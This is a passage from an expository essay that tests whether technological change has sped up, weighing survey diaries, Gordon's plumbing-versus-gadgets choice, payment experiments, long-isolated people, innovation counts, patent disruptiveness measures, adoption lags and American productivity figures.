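Both predictions had come true, but Caplan suspected that people had not taken the diary seriously. He pointed out that an hour with a paper book or on a walk without gadgets is hard to tell from the same hour in 1949. One reader countered that even a walk was better with modern shoes and a moisture-wicking shirt, and another said that few of the non-fiction books they had read that year could have been written in 1949. A commenter called gwern objected that if Caplan distrusted answers of 1, he should also have distrusted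 answers of 0.

Even if every respondent answered carefully and honestly, a yes-or-no question gives an hour with one glance at a phone the same score as an hour that would have been impossible without the internet. Anyone who uses a computer at work, a phone on the way home and a television in the evening will soon reach the maximum for both periods. Once both medians are at 1, they can't show which period contributed more, and Caplan's second prediction was bound to succeed because 1 is less than three times 1.

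The sample made a high score more likely because, as one commenter noted, people who had seen Caplan's request must have been using a web browser, an invention of the 1990s. Others suggested better questions that would have left room for the two periods' scores to differ, such as how many minutes of the hour an innovation had improved, or how much better it had made the hour on a scale from 0 to 1.

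The dates were also a problem. The earlier period lasted forty years and the later one not quite twenty-three, so equal scores would imply that the pace was about 1.7 times as fast in the later period. Caplan also did not ask about anything before 1950. Gordon, Krugman and Sumner all think that the fastest change came largely or entirely before then, so even a perfect diary with these two questions could not have shown whether they were right. That would have required a third question, about 1910 to 1949 for example, and a respondent who remembered to count older inventions such as the light bulb.

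Respondents also have the burden of dating the innovations. One reader hadn't answered because they had no idea when the things around them were invented, and wondered whether an IKEA lamp counted as an innovation. Another pointed out that a Gore-Tex raincoat could be dated by when it was invented or by when it came into common use. People could instead list what they used during the hour, and a researcher could look up the dates afterwards.

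### Plumbing or gadgets

Gordon prefers to make people choose. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he gives readers two options, which McArdle reprints in *What's Better, Cell Phones or Indoor Toilets?* (2013). Under option A, they keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, but can use nothing invented since. Under option B, they get everything up to Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but must carry water into the house and waste out of it, even at three in the morning in the rain. According to the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers*, Gordon says his audiences "guffaw" because option A is so obviously better.

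They are probably right about the toilets. But Gordon compares the electronics of a single decade with plumbing that took most of a century to reach American homes. Comparing equal periods would be a better test of pace. Researchers could ask people whether they would rather lose what came into ordinary homes from 2002 to 2012 or what came into them from 1930 to 1940. Many would still keep the refrigerator and give up the iPad, but the choice would no longer be so obvious.

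Option A also lets people keep the web, email and online shopping as they were in 2002, so the choice doesn't measure the value of the internet as a whole. *Plumbing vs Internet, Revisited*, a personal essay, is about a harder choice between giving up indoor plumbing and giving up the internet. Its author had spent months without plumbing on camping trips and during power cuts, but around 2000 would still have kept plumbing, because losing a dial-up connection would barely have changed daily life. By 2005 the author was leaning towards keeping the internet, and by 2010 "there was no question".

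This is more interesting evidence than a show of hands, because one person answered the same question at several dates. Plumbing was no worse in 2010 than in 2000, so the change of mind must have come from the internet and how much shopping, study and work had moved onto it. This suggests that much changed in those ten years for at least one heavy user of computers. However, the essay was written long afterwards, and people are not very good at remembering what they used to think.

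Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, thinks Gordon is wrong and that hundreds of millions of people have actually faced the choice. The essay quotes his description of farmers in Yunnan, China, who had no running water, grid electricity or toilets, but did have social media accounts and mobile phones, which they charged from solar panels. Kelly had stayed in many of their homes and thought they could at least have afforded an outhouse if they had wanted one. He concludes that people almost universally choose "connection before plumbing".

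But American farmers bought things in a similar order. In 1945 far more farms had a radio than running water, yet few people would infer that radio mattered more, since a radio is much easier to install. Kelly's best reply is the missing outhouses, because an outhouse needs no pipes or pump. However, an outhouse is a poor substitute for the indoor toilet in Gordon's example, so a family that doesn't build an outhouse has not turned down indoor plumbing.

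### The price of doing without

Economists have measured choices like these by asking how much money people would need to go without something. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers describe experiments in which participants chose between keeping a digital service and giving it up for a payment. In some experiments the money was real, and participants received it only if they stayed off the service. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month.

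Users valued other services far more. MIT Sloan reports that the median user would need to be paid $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 to give up email and $3,648 to give up digital maps. Most people get these services free, so the sums count against Gordon's argument that digital technology can't have mattered very much because it accounts for such a small share of spending.

GDP counts what people pay, whereas these experiments try to measure *consumer surplus*. *How much is social media worth?* defines this as the most a consumer would pay for a service minus its price. If someone would pay $500 a year for a map that costs nothing, the surplus is $500 and the sale adds nothing to GDP. The same article cites an estimate that eBay buyers gained $7 billion of surplus in 2003. Official statistics can therefore miss large benefits from digital services, as they do with tap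 water.

But the amount people would demand to give up a service today doesn't measure how fast life changed when it arrived. Suppose a town gets piped water in 1900 and its water supply never changes again. In 1905 the wells still work and people remember how to carry buckets, so a family might give up the pipes for a year in return for a modest sum. By 2005 the wells are gone and the houses have washing machines, so the same family would want a fortune, even though the water supply hasn't changed.

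The internet raises the same difficulty over a shorter time. Somebody who gave up search engines in 1999 could still use a library and a telephone directory. The $17,530 therefore reflects both how useful search engines are and the disappearance of the alternatives. It also matters that each participant would have given up search engines while their employers and friends kept using them.

Fast change can also result in a low price. A household that moves from videotapes to DVDs and then to streaming within thirty years might accept very little money to give up streaming, because it could go back to DVDs and still watch a film. The price measures the advantage of the latest technology over the next best one and leaves out the earlier steps.

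For the same reason, prices for separate services can't be added together. The medians for search, email and maps sum to $29,592, but a typical person would want a different amount for losing all three. A traveller who loses digital maps can search for directions, and one who loses search can open a map, so losing both would be worse than the two separate prices suggest. Other combinations could be worth less than their sum, since giving up one service frees time for the rest.

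To compare two periods, economists would need to know how much money people in each would require to give up a service, and nobody in 1910 offered a sample of New Yorkers money to live without electric light. Economists could ask people today how much they would want for giving it up, but the answers would measure how much people depend on electric light now. They can, however, repeat the experiments every few years. If people require a larger payment to give up the same service while its alternatives stay available, that would be fair evidence that they benefit from it more than before.

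### People who really were away

Some people really have missed decades. In 1936 Karp Lykov took his family into the Siberian forest. The Lykovs were Old Believers, members of a long-persecuted Russian religious community, and they lived there without outside contact until Soviet geologists found them in 1978. The journalist Vasily Peskov visited them over many years and described what they made of the modern world.

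Lykov had already noticed the satellites, which he saw as stars that had begun to move quickly across the sky, and had worked out that people must have sent them up. Cellophane amazed him, since it looked to him like glass but crumpled in the hand. He would not believe that men had walked on the Moon.

Food wrapping impressed Lykov more than satellites did, which suggests that a sleeper's surprise does not track the amount of change. He had a rough explanation for satellites but had never imagined the wrapping. His family also did not represent the Russia they had left. They lived in the forest with little more than hand tools, so part of the gap between them and the geologists dated from well before 1936.

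Long-term prisoners are cut off from the outside world for reasons that have less to do with their attitude to it. Otis Johnson left prison in New York in 2014 after 44 years. In a short film for Al Jazeera, he recalled walking through Times Square among people who seemed to be talking to themselves. The wires in their ears made him think of secret agents. He was also struck by the moving advertisements in the windows, the strangely coloured drinks in the supermarket and the lack of public telephones.

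Murphy claims that no major invention arrived between 1970 and 2015, and Johnson was away for almost the same years. Murphy could reply that most of what Johnson noticed was new kinds of telephone and screen, and some groceries. Noah Smith, who thinks the internet has transformed how people socialise, could answer that Johnson saw this transformation in the changed behaviour of a whole crowd. Both readings are fair, and one man's story isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

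Prisoners differ from Rip van Winkle because many of them watch television, read newspapers and talk to new arrivals. Someone may have seen hundreds of smartphones on a screen without ever holding one. Researchers who study prisoners' access to digital technology, such as the criminologist Yvonne Jewkes and the internet scholar Bianca Reisdorf, are therefore more concerned with exclusion than with astonishment. Former prisoners may need to go online to look for work, claim benefits or manage a bank account after years with little or no chance to practise.

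Krugman's test was whether a visitor to another period could cope, and for a released prisoner that depends on the task. A man who went to prison in 1970 can probably make himself supper when he gets out, much as Krugman would expect, but he may need help to apply for a job. To find out whether change has sped up, researchers would have to compare him with people who served equally long sentences in an earlier period, such as 1896 to 1940, and who had about as much news of the outside world.

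## Counting inventions

Too few people have missed decades of the world to test whether change has sped up. Lists of inventions cover every period, and anyone can count the entries for each decade. But the same history can look like an acceleration or a decline, depending on which inventions are listed and whether the count is divided by population, which has grown greatly.

### A peak in 1873

The physicist Jonathan Huebner, who worked at a US Navy research centre in California, had noticed that promised technologies kept arriving later than predicted. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) started from a chronology of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. It lists 8,583 important events, of which he used the 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages. He divided the number of events in each year by the world's population and called the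 result the rate of innovation. The highest ten-year average came around 1845. A smooth curve fitted to the yearly figures peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century.

He thinks technology is approaching an economic limit, beyond which inventions may be possible but not worth their cost. His example is a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, which engineers could dig but nobody could afford. In the *New Scientist* article *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), he compares technology to a tree and says people have found most of the trunk and major branches, leaving twigs and leaves to fill in. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

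Those percentages depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Huebner fitted a modified bell curve, which must eventually fall towards zero, so it would imply some limit whatever the data. He argues that a bell curve fits better than unlimited exponential growth. But a rate that levelled off, or that fell for a century and then recovered, would fit neither model.

His most famous forecast was that the rate would fall below three events a year per billion people in 2024, lower than the best rate of the Dark Ages. With about eight billion people, that would still be roughly 24 important events a year. He told Adler that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages.

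The decline also looks very different without the division by population. Multiplying his fitted rate by the number of people alive gives the total number of events per year:

| Year | World population (billions) | Events a year per billion people | Events a year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.6 | 16 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |

The total rate of innovation, unadjusted for population, peaked around 1980 instead of 1873 and was higher in 2000 than in 1900. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but claims that population grew even faster.

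### What to divide by

The futurists John Smart, Theodore Modis and Joseph Coates soon published criticisms. *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?* (Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley, 2021) summarises two of their main points: that it is practically impossible to measure innovation objectively, and that adjusting for population had fundamentally distorted the picture.

In *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), Modis objects that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. Suppose a world of one billion people has 300 million in industrial countries, who produce 30 important inventions a year. Later, the industrial countries have 600 million people and produce 60 inventions a year, while the world's population has grown to four billion. The industrial countries are as inventive per person as before, but the world rate has halved,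 from 30 inventions per billion people to 15.

Huebner had partly anticipated this by dividing the number of US patents granted to residents by the US population. The result peaked in 1916, and the growth of poor countries can't explain the decline after that. He also argued that dividing by population was generous. World income per head grew almost tenfold in the twentieth century while population grew less than fourfold, so dividing by income per head would have made innovation fall faster. That is true, but it doesn't show that either is the right divisor, because dividing by any quantity that grows faster than the number of inventions will produce a decline.

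The right divisor depends on the question. Huebner wanted to know how hard it is for an average person to develop something new, so he needed to measure how many people are trying. Rip van Winkle wakes up to all the inventions, however many people it took to make them, so the total is the better measure for his comparison. Huebner's own total rose for most of the twentieth century. The essay *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* draws the same distinction for science, between progress per person and total progress, and finds no slowdown on some of its measures.

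The American patent evidence has also weakened over time. According to Reason (2005), Huebner's patent rate fell by half from its peak to 1985, then recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Smart used different patent office tables and put the recovery at 95% of the peak, according to a passage of his review quoted in stbalbach's forum thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). Brookings' *Patenting Prosperity* (2016) reports that American inventors were patenting at the highest rate since the Industrial Revolution. So patents per person no longer follow a bell curve with a peak in 1916. The higher rate doesn't prove that invention sped up, because a company can divide one idea among several patents and, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out, patent law changed a great deal over the period.

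### Who chose the 7,198 events?

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner had used an arbitrary list and so could not get a meaningful result. The Adam Smith Institute reports some evidence against this, from a 2012 comparison by the researcher Michael Woodley. Huebner's figures had a correlation of 0.865 with those in *Human Accomplishment*, Charles Murray's study of great figures and events in the arts and sciences. Two lists that agree so closely are unlikely to be arbitrary, though their compilers may have overlooked the same things. Murray's study also ends in 1950, so it can't confirm any decline after that.

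Smart's more interesting complaint is that innovation has moved "under the hood", into computer processes that nobody records as inventions. Designing and building a modern car takes an enormous amount of computation, but a chronicler sees only another car. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, "then it is probably a minor event." This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to count what a sleeper would notice, but it is less convincing if the aim is to measure technology, since many small improvements to an engine can matter more than one named invention.

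Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, agree with part of Smart's complaint, saying that lists overrate single inventions when much progress comes through a long series of them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested to Adler that researchers instead track capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. Singh and colleagues did something similar for almost the whole US patent system. They divided it into 1,757 kinds of technology and used the pattern of citations between patents to estimate how fast each improves. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical devices that treat hair and wrinkles to 228.8% a year for a type of network software.

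These rates vary enormously between technologies, but they don't show whether the pace is rising. Based on earlier measurements of about 30 technologies, Singh and colleagues assume that each technology improves at a roughly constant percentage rate for decades. On that assumption, progress could accelerate in percentage terms only if people came to rely more on the fastest-improving technologies, most of which are software.

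### Milestones since the Big Bang

Other writers count a few dozen turning points instead of thousands of events. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of milestones from sources including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. His chart shows how long ago each milestone happened and how much time passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the value by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present. Kurzweil used other people's lists to answer the charge that he had picked convenient events.

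But a straight line on such a chart is easy to get. If someone chooses one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago, the gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line. Someone who made the same kind of list in 1500 would get the same line, ending in 1500. People who summarise all of history often choose events this way, with a few from prehistory, a few from antiquity and a few from the last century.

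Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, found a clear case of this in one of his sources, Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. In places, Sagan seems to have reported something for each month or each second, as if the calendar rather than the events had set the spacing.

Modis used many of the same lists as Kurzweil and came to the opposite conclusion. He combined 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the present. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. So a milestone followed by another after 50 years adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100 years. An exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve both fitted the results, but the bell-shaped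 curve fitted somewhat better. On that curve, change was fastest around 1990.

The two curves are almost the same until the twentieth century, so choosing between them depends on the most recent milestones. Of the twelve lists Modis had collected, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis added a thirteenth of his own partly to fill the gap. The data used to judge whether change has peaked therefore comes mostly from Modis, who was also testing the theory.

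Modis forecast that new milestones would arrive in 2008, 2015 and 2018 if the gaps between them kept shrinking exponentially, while his bell-shaped curve put the next one around 2033. In an update twenty years later, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that none of the first three had arrived. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the previous one, the internet and genome sequencing. The bell-shaped curve was slightly closer, since it had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential curve about 13.

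On his latest list, the last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. He expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050 and thinks it will add less complexity than AI. Under his definition, however, no one can know how much AI has added until the next milestone arrives. His results also depend heavily on the dates he chooses. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years instead of 28. By his formula, the internet would then have added about 65% more complexity than he estimates, and a peak would be harder to see.

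### How gaps in the record create a curve

Lists of inventions usually include a larger share of recent inventions than of older ones, and this *recency bias in the record* can make invention appear to accelerate when its pace is constant. Suppose that people make exactly 100 important inventions every half-century. A historian writing in 2000 knows the recent ones well and lists 80 from the last half-century, but only 40 from the one before and 20 from the one before that, so the number of inventions appears to double each half-century.

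| Period | Share that the historian includes | Tally if people always make 100 | Tally if people make 200, then 150, then 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850-1900 | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| 1900-1950 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 1950-2000 | 80% | 80 | 80 |

The tally doubles every fifty years even though the pace never changed. In the last column, the tally still doubles even though the pace halves over the century. Nobody could find the mistake by studying the list more closely, because the missing inventions aren't on it.

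In *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, the computer scientist Peter Turney (1999) warned that better records of the recent past may give the illusion of more innovations, in fossils as well as in human culture. He added that more people will produce more innovations, and proposed correcting for population growth, as Huebner later did. He also noted that a count needs an objective threshold of importance. Turney raised these problems even though he believed that cultural evolution was accelerating.

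Turney suggested measuring how long a technology lasts before something better replaces it. If change is accelerating, these lifetimes should get shorter. An incomplete historical record distorts this measure less than it distorts a count of inventions, because a historian can follow a few well-documented technologies from start to finish. But Turney admits that technologies don't form species and that it's hard to decide when one has died out. For example, the telegraph could be said to have ended when companies stopped sending telegrams, or to survive in email.

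Recency bias makes Huebner's decline more credible, because it should have inflated his counts for recent years. His source lists 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and a historian in 2200 would be very unlikely to give the shuttle so much space. Huebner reasonably argues that removing minor improvements like these would make the decline steeper. But historians can take decades to recognise an important invention, and a list published in 2004 may have missed some from the 1990s. Comparing older chronologies with newer ones would help separate these effects. If a book from 1950 has many more entries for 1900 to 1950 than a book from 2000 does, the older book probably included events that later seemed minor.

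### Asking scientists to choose

Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen compared the importance of discoveries instead of counting them. For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, they asked scientists to look at pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and choose the more important one. A physicist might have to choose between the neutron and the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often discoveries from each decade were chosen.

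In physics, discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s did best, and those from later decades generally did worse. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries did slightly better than earlier ones. Because spending on science and the number of scientists had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each important discovery now takes far more effort than it once did.

Missing records are hardly a problem, because the Nobel committees have kept a complete list since 1901. But the committees give out about the same number of prizes every year, so the survey can detect an increase in the quality of the winning discoveries but not in the number of great discoveries. The comparison also stops around 1990, because few later discoveries had won a prize yet. Physicists learn about the neutron as students, as part of the foundations of their subject. If scientists are like the people who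 preferred inventions older than themselves, they may overrate early discoveries. This makes the results for chemistry and medicine more impressive, because any such bias would have worked against them.

### Letting later patents decide

Other researchers use later patents to judge which earlier ones mattered. Bryan Kelly and three co-authors (2021) compared the wording of US patents going back to 1840. According to a note on methods by the investment firm Pictet, this approach treats a patent as important if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The difference suggests that the idea was new, and the resemblance suggests that other inventors took it up.

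Kelly and co-authors found three waves of breakthroughs rather than one peak. Electricity and transport drove the first in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity the second in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications the third after 1980. The first two waves fit Gordon's special century well, but the third doesn't fit a simple story of decline since 1970. However, their measure is based on what inventors wrote about, so it doesn't show how much households changed. A new field with its own vocabulary, such as software, may also look more original than a better engine described in familiar words.

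Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) used citations instead of words and found a steep decline. For each patent, they counted the later patents that cite it or the earlier work it builds on. They subtracted the number that cite both from the number that cite only the patent, then divided by the total. If six later patents cite only the new patent, two cite both it and its predecessors, and two cite only the predecessors, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. Scores range from −1, when later inventors always cite the patent alongside older work, to 1, when the patent has completely displaced that work.

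UNIDO's *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* presents Park, Leahey and Funk's results for 3.9 million patents. Between 1980 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score fell by 93.5% in computers and communications and by 96.4% in drugs and medicine, though the decline levelled off between 2000 and 2005. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly stable. The average fell because the number of other papers and patents grew so much. Huebner's problem of the divisor applies here too, since a sleeper would care more about the number of disruptive inventions than about the average patent.

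Critics soon questioned whether the decline was real. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder, in *The illusive slump of disruptive patents* (2023), pointed out that the data left out citations to patents from before 1976. If all the predecessors in the example above dated from the 1960s, the two patents that cited both would seem to cite only the new patent, and the two that cited only the predecessors would disappear. The score would rise from 0.4 to 1. Patents from 1980 built on work from before 1976 much more often than patents from 2010 did, so the missing citations make the early patents look more disruptive than they were. Macher and his co-authors attribute 88% of the reported decline in patents' disruptiveness to this gap, and find that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980.

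Here the missing records made the past look more inventive, though such gaps usually make it look less so. A 2024 paper by Vincent Holst and colleagues found a similar fault in the data on scientific papers. Papers with no recorded references automatically got the highest possible score, but many of them did have references, which the database had missed. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains after they allow for such papers. The criticism of the patent data seems more damaging, because it explains most of the fall with a gap that everyone can see. Even so, *Synthesis of innovation and obsolescence* (2025) took the decline for granted, listing falling disruptiveness among "increasingly apparent trends".

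Measures of this kind now cover AI too. RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress* presents an index of new conceptual breakthroughs in neural networks and machine learning, which was highest from 2015 to 2018 and then fell back to its earlier level. Someone who slept from 2018 to 2026 would find the decline surprising, because hardly anyone outside the field had talked to a capable chatbot in 2018, and by 2026 more than a billion people were using AI.

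## Adoption speed, productivity and social indicators

An invention changes the world a sleeper wakes to only if people use it, and a list of inventions doesn't show how many people did. Economists have measured how soon technologies reach different countries, and how much more an economy produces from the same labour and machinery. Sociologists have tracked changes in marriage, work and religion over the same period. Technologies now spread faster than in the nineteenth century, but American productivity growth and social change both slowed after about 1970.

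### How soon a technology arrives

A country's adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first arrival there. Few countries recorded when their first telephone or lorry arrived, so the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated arrival dates from how use of each technology later grew. Use typically grows rapidly in a technology's first years in a country and then more slowly, so rapid growth suggests a recent arrival. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, they studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 47 years, and newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention than older ones.

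In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Counted from | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
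| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

By one set of estimates, a technology invented a century after another takes about half as long to reach rich countries and about 30% as long to reach developing countries.

The most recent lags are less reliable. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but electric cars from a General Motors prototype. Their data end in 2023, so no country can have a 4G lag of more than 14 years, and a 2009 invention that needs forty years to spread can't appear in the sample. The decline among technologies invented before 1990 is better evidence, and is still substantial, at about 0.9% for each later year of invention.

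Shrinking adoption lags speed up change in a country, but the pace falls back once the lags stop shrinking. Suppose inventors produce one important technology every ten years and each takes fifty years to reach a certain country. People there get a new technology every ten years. If the lag then falls by five years with each invention, a new technology arrives every five years, and a sleeper misses twice as many. After ten inventions the lag reaches zero, and the interval returns to ten years. Some of the rapid change in poorer countries since 1970 is probably temporary for this reason.

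A technology can also arrive in a country long before most people there can use it. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) notes that only 12% of Africans had access to 5G networks in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans. The report attributes much of the difference in adoption speed between technologies to infrastructure. Generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release because the internet was already in place, while clean energy technologies have typically taken decades to reach 1% of their market.

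### When does the clock start?

A popular chart makes a similar point about American consumers. It shows how many years passed between a technology's invention and its use by a quarter of Americans, and the time shortens from the telephone to the World Wide Web. *Chart of the Week* (DeSilver, 2014), written for Pew Research Center, reproduced a version from *The Economist* and called the rate of adoption "ever-accelerating" in its title.

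The trend depends on the year from which each technology's adoption is counted. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* criticises a version on the news site Vox that counts television from 1926, when John Logie Baird first demonstrated it in public but shops did not yet sell sets. The same version counts the mobile phone from 1983 and the internet from 1991, when ordinary customers were beginning to get access to them.

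How long television took to spread depends heavily on the starting date. According to Gizmodo Australia, 8% of Americans had a set in 1950 and 59% of households had one in 1954, so ownership passed a quarter in about 1951, 25 years after Baird's demonstration. *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating*, an article from the American technology think tank ITIF, says that half of homes had a television eight years after sets went on sale. That would put the start of sales around 1945, and ownership would have taken about six years from then to reach a quarter.

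The internet then loses its lead. Pietist Schoolman's *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012) reports that it reached 10% of American homes in 1994 and 50% in 2001, so it passed a quarter in about 1997. That is also six years if counted from 1991, but 14 if counted from 1983, the date that Fink and colleagues use. Total Retail's *How Quickly Have Consumers Adopted Media Technology?* likewise reports that television and the internet each took eight years to reach half of households once they were readily available.

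Pietist Schoolman's figures measure the time a technology took to go from 10% of homes to 50%, which avoids the problem. The video recorder was fastest, at two years. Radio and the microwave oven took five, the mobile phone six and the internet seven. The telephone took 32 years, the dishwasher 33 and the washing machine 34. Radio spread in the 1920s and the dishwasher mostly after 1963, so the list gives little support to the idea that adoption has steadily accelerated.

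Some technologies spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with the pace of invention. ITIF notes that most Americans were too poor to afford a telephone when it first went on sale. The telephone company also had to run a wire to each house, whereas a radio needed only a battery or a socket. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) accepts that the chart's data are fairly accurate but disputes the suggestion that ever-faster adoption is a property of technology itself. The chart also leaves out products that never caught on. Home robots went on sale in 2002 and consumer 3D printers in 2010, and ITIF notes that neither came close to reaching half of homes.

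Adoption speed hardly matters for a sleeper who is away for 65 years. The telephone and the radio would both go from rare to common during the sleep, although the telephone took decades longer. Adoption speed makes a large difference only for short sleeps. Someone who fell asleep in 1950 and woke in 1954 would have found a television in most living rooms.

### American productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It can rise because workers have more machines, more schooling or better technology. Economists estimate growth in total factor productivity by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours of work by 1% and capital by 2%, and economists weight labour at 0.7 and capital at 0.3. Labour and capital then contribute (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) = 1.3 percentage points of growth, so total factor productivity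 grew by 1.7%.

In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), Gordon also subtracts the effect of education. He finds that American output per hour grew by 1.5% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Education and capital contributed about the same amount in each period, so nearly all the difference came from total factor productivity. MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) gives his growth rates for shorter periods. Compounding these rates gives the last two columns here.

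| Period | Growth of total factor productivity, % a year | Level at the end (1920 = 100) | Average gain in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920-1970 | 1.89 | 255 | 3.1 |
| 1970-1994 | 0.57 | 292 | 1.6 |
| 1994-2004 | 1.03 | 324 | 3.2 |
| 2004-2014 | 0.40 | 337 | 1.3 |

Productivity growth slowed after 1970 in absolute as well as proportional terms. Philippon's finding that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year could explain why the growth rate fell, but on Gordon's figures the yearly gains also shrank. During the revival between 1994 and 2004, the growth rate was little more than half that of 1920-1970, but the average absolute gain per year was slightly larger.

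Gordon attributes the revival to a change that offices and shops could make only once. In 1970 typists retyped whole documents and shop assistants telephoned for approval of credit card payments. By 2005 offices had flat screens connected to the web, and he sees little change over the next ten years. An office worker who slept from 1970 to 2005 would have had to learn the job again, but one who slept from 2005 to 2015 would not.

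These figures end in 2014, too early to show any effect from recent advances in AI. Gordon predicted that output per hour would grow by only 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, even allowing for robots, AI and driverless vehicles.

Productivity grew fastest decades after the inventions that Gordon considers most important. The management writer Peter Drucker, whom Kavanagh and colleagues quote, claimed in 1969 that most of the inventions behind modern industry dated from the fifty years before the end of the First World War. He described 1918 to 1968 as a time of "relative stability in technologies and industries". Gordon regards almost the same half-century as the fastest period of technological progress in American history. Drucker was dating the inventions themselves, whereas productivity figures reflect when people put them to use.

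A steady pace of progress can also require more and more effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, whom ITIF quotes, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A sleeper would see the better computers but not the extra research effort. That effort matters for predictions because companies can't keep multiplying their research staff by 18 indefinitely.

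### What the output figures miss

The economic historian Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, denies that slow productivity growth shows slow technological progress. Economists calculate total factor productivity from GDP, which he argues they designed for a "wheat-and-steel economy". A farm that grows twice as much wheat adds to measured output. Mokyr explains in an article for VoxEU that software may add little, because it can cost a great deal to design but almost nothing to copy. Free services also add little, even though people would want thousands of dollars to give them up.

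Quality is another problem, because a price index can't easily compare an iPhone with a 1957 equivalent that nobody could have bought. Mokyr cites a half-serious calculation by the economist Brad DeLong that an iPhone built with 1957 technology would have cost $150 trillion.

Gordon agrees that GDP misses a lot but thinks it missed more before 1970. It left out most of the value of clean running water, indoor bathrooms and the survival of infants. The consumer price index didn't include cars until 1936, after they had improved greatly. In recent decades, statisticians have adjusted prices for better computers and other equipment.

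Errors in the statistics can explain a slowdown only if they grew. Gordon's growth rate fell from 1.89% before 1970 to 0.57% in the following 24 years, so to cancel the fall, the statistics would have to understate annual growth by about 1.3 percentage points more in the later period. Mokyr believes the error is growing, but his examples don't show that it grew by that much. The economist John Fernald told MIT Technology Review that the slowdown was real. He had found that any growth from apps and other digital advances was too small to offset the lack of broader progress.

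Gordon's reply is strongest for the years before 1950, when clean water and falling infant mortality did the most good. It is weaker for the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity also grew quickly but infant mortality was already low. Comparing those decades with the ones after 1970 therefore depends more on how well the statistics account for computers, the internet and medicine.

Mokyr also thinks that Gordon's productivity data reveal little about the rate of innovation, but that the descriptions of daily life in Gordon's book reveal a great deal. This favours the thought experiment, because those descriptions are close to what a sleeper would see.

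### A fifth of the economy at a time

DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, a draft for a university course, offers a different picture.

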